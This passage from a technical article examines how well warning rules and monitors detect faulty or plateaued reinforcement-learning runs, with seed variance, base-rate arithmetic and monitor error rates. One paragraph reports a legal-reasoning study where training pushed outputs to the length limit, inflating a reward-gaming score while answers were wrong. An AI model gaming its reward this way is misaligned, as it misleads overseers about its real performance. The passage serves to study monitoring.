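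Wang and colleagues then replaced this rule, for the running and hopping tasks, with one that compares average reward in the two halves of the trial run. The false alarms stopped, but the results hardly improved. On the hopping task the agent scored 472 after a final training run of only 1,000 episodes, compared with 525 under the faulty rule and 882 for an agent that trained for 1,600 episodes without help from Haiku. Wang and colleagues think training time, not the reward, was the main limit.

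The grid-world evidence of false alarms is weaker than it first appears. Success on a corridor task rose from 71% to 100% when the first rule was removed, and the paper suggests that false alarms had been triggering harmful revisions. But success on the same task fell from 71% to 18% when the plateau rule was removed, even though that rule could not have fired. With only three random seeds per setting, reruns alone can evidently move the result by 50 points.

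The controls help to show how much the warnings themselves contribute. Each setting used about ten seeds.

| What Haiku received after each trial run | Key-and-door task | Corridor task |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of common failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus the rules' warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Most of the gain came from the list, which is the same for every run. The warnings added 10 and 16 points, but both differences could be due to chance. In a stricter comparison, the first draft of the reward was written with the same instructions and list as the revisions. Across three language models and two tasks, revising with the warnings changed success by between −5.6 and +15.7 points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

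Calibration was also difficult. Raising the reward threshold from 0.3 to 1.0 increased success on the key-and-door task from 80% to 99% but lowered it on the corridor task from 74% to 48%, and results differed between seeds by up to 48 points. Lengthening the trial run helped more clearly on the corridor task, where success was 49% with 300 episodes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800, though again with three seeds each. The equivalent for a language model is to wait for more steps before applying a rule.

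False alarms happen in language-model training too. Verma treats token entropy below a set floor as a warning of collapse, and once stopped a run early because its entropy was low. After Verma resumed the run, it reached the highest score on held-out problems of any run in the comparison. Verma now recommends stopping rules based on held-out scores once a run is known to be stable.

### How often a warning is right

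A rule that catches most settled runs can still be wrong about nearly half of the runs it flags. The figures below are illustrative, because no study reports detection rates for partial-credit plateaus in language models. Suppose that 30% of plateaus are settled policies, and that average length falls in 90% of settled runs and 30% of the others. Out of 1,000 plateaus, the signal flags 270 of the 300 settled runs and 210 of the other 700. So 270 of the 480 flagged runs, or 56%, have settled.

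The share of flags that are correct falls quickly when settling is less common. If only 10% of plateaus are settled, the same signal flags 90 settled runs and 270 others, so 25% of the flags are correct.

A second signal helps if its errors are independent of the first signal's. Suppose it detects 80% of settled runs and wrongly flags 20% of the others. Of the 480 runs that the first signal flagged, it would also flag 216 that have settled and 42 that haven't, so 84% of the runs that both signals flag have settled.

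Real signals share causes, though. Reinforcement learning can make answers more concise and lower pass@k in the same run without any settling. The figure is 67% if the second signal wrongly flags half of the first signal's false alarms, leaving 105, but stays at 56% if the second signal adds no information. Run A's pass@16 and full-solution rate, for example, should count as one piece of evidence.

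The closest measured error rates come from Zhao and colleagues, who tested monitors on 100 real training runs that failed and 200 similar healthy ones. They set each monitor to allow about one false alarm per five healthy runs. The best one, a statistical model using features of the training curves, caught 41 failures and stopped 41 healthy runs, so half of its alarms were false. Language models given the logs, settings and code caught 22% to 36% of the failures. A threshold on policy drift caught 51%, but the researchers had used a similar criterion to label 38 of the 100 runs as failures.

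These failures were events such as reward collapses and sudden jumps in the loss, which are easier to see than a partial-credit plateau. The monitors would probably do no better on plateaus from the same logs. A language model reading the same log does not provide an independent signal, and adding its judgement to the curve features barely improved the ranking of failing runs above healthy ones. The gains were 0.013 and 0.018 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and both could be zero.

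A signal can also fail because it depends on the same features as the reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained models for legal reasoning and tracked a score meant to reveal reward gaming. The score depended mostly on length, and training pushed outputs to the length limit. Scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 before training, but afterwards nearly every output scored about 0.99 and nearly every answer was wrong. The same could happen to an attempt rate if the judge model relies on features that partial credit rewards, such as printed output or a long list of functions.

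The control run and the test of reach are better second signals because they produce new data under different conditions. If run A's control keeps its full-solution rate while run A loses it, ordinary conciseness can't explain the difference, though seed variation still could. When the gap is small, a second seed for each run can help test that possibility.

Published accuracy figures for automatic diagnosis need the same care. *Deep4ge* (2026) is a collection of 14,227 neural network training runs, of which 9,845 are faulty, so a program that labels every run faulty gets an F1 score of 0.818 on it. F1 combines the share of flagged runs that are faulty with the share of faulty runs that are flagged. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) found that the accuracy gained from extra logging did not carry over to programs absent from the diagnostic tool's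 training data. A developer who tunes an attempt-rate threshold on old coding runs should therefore test it on a different kind of problem before letting it stop runs automatically.
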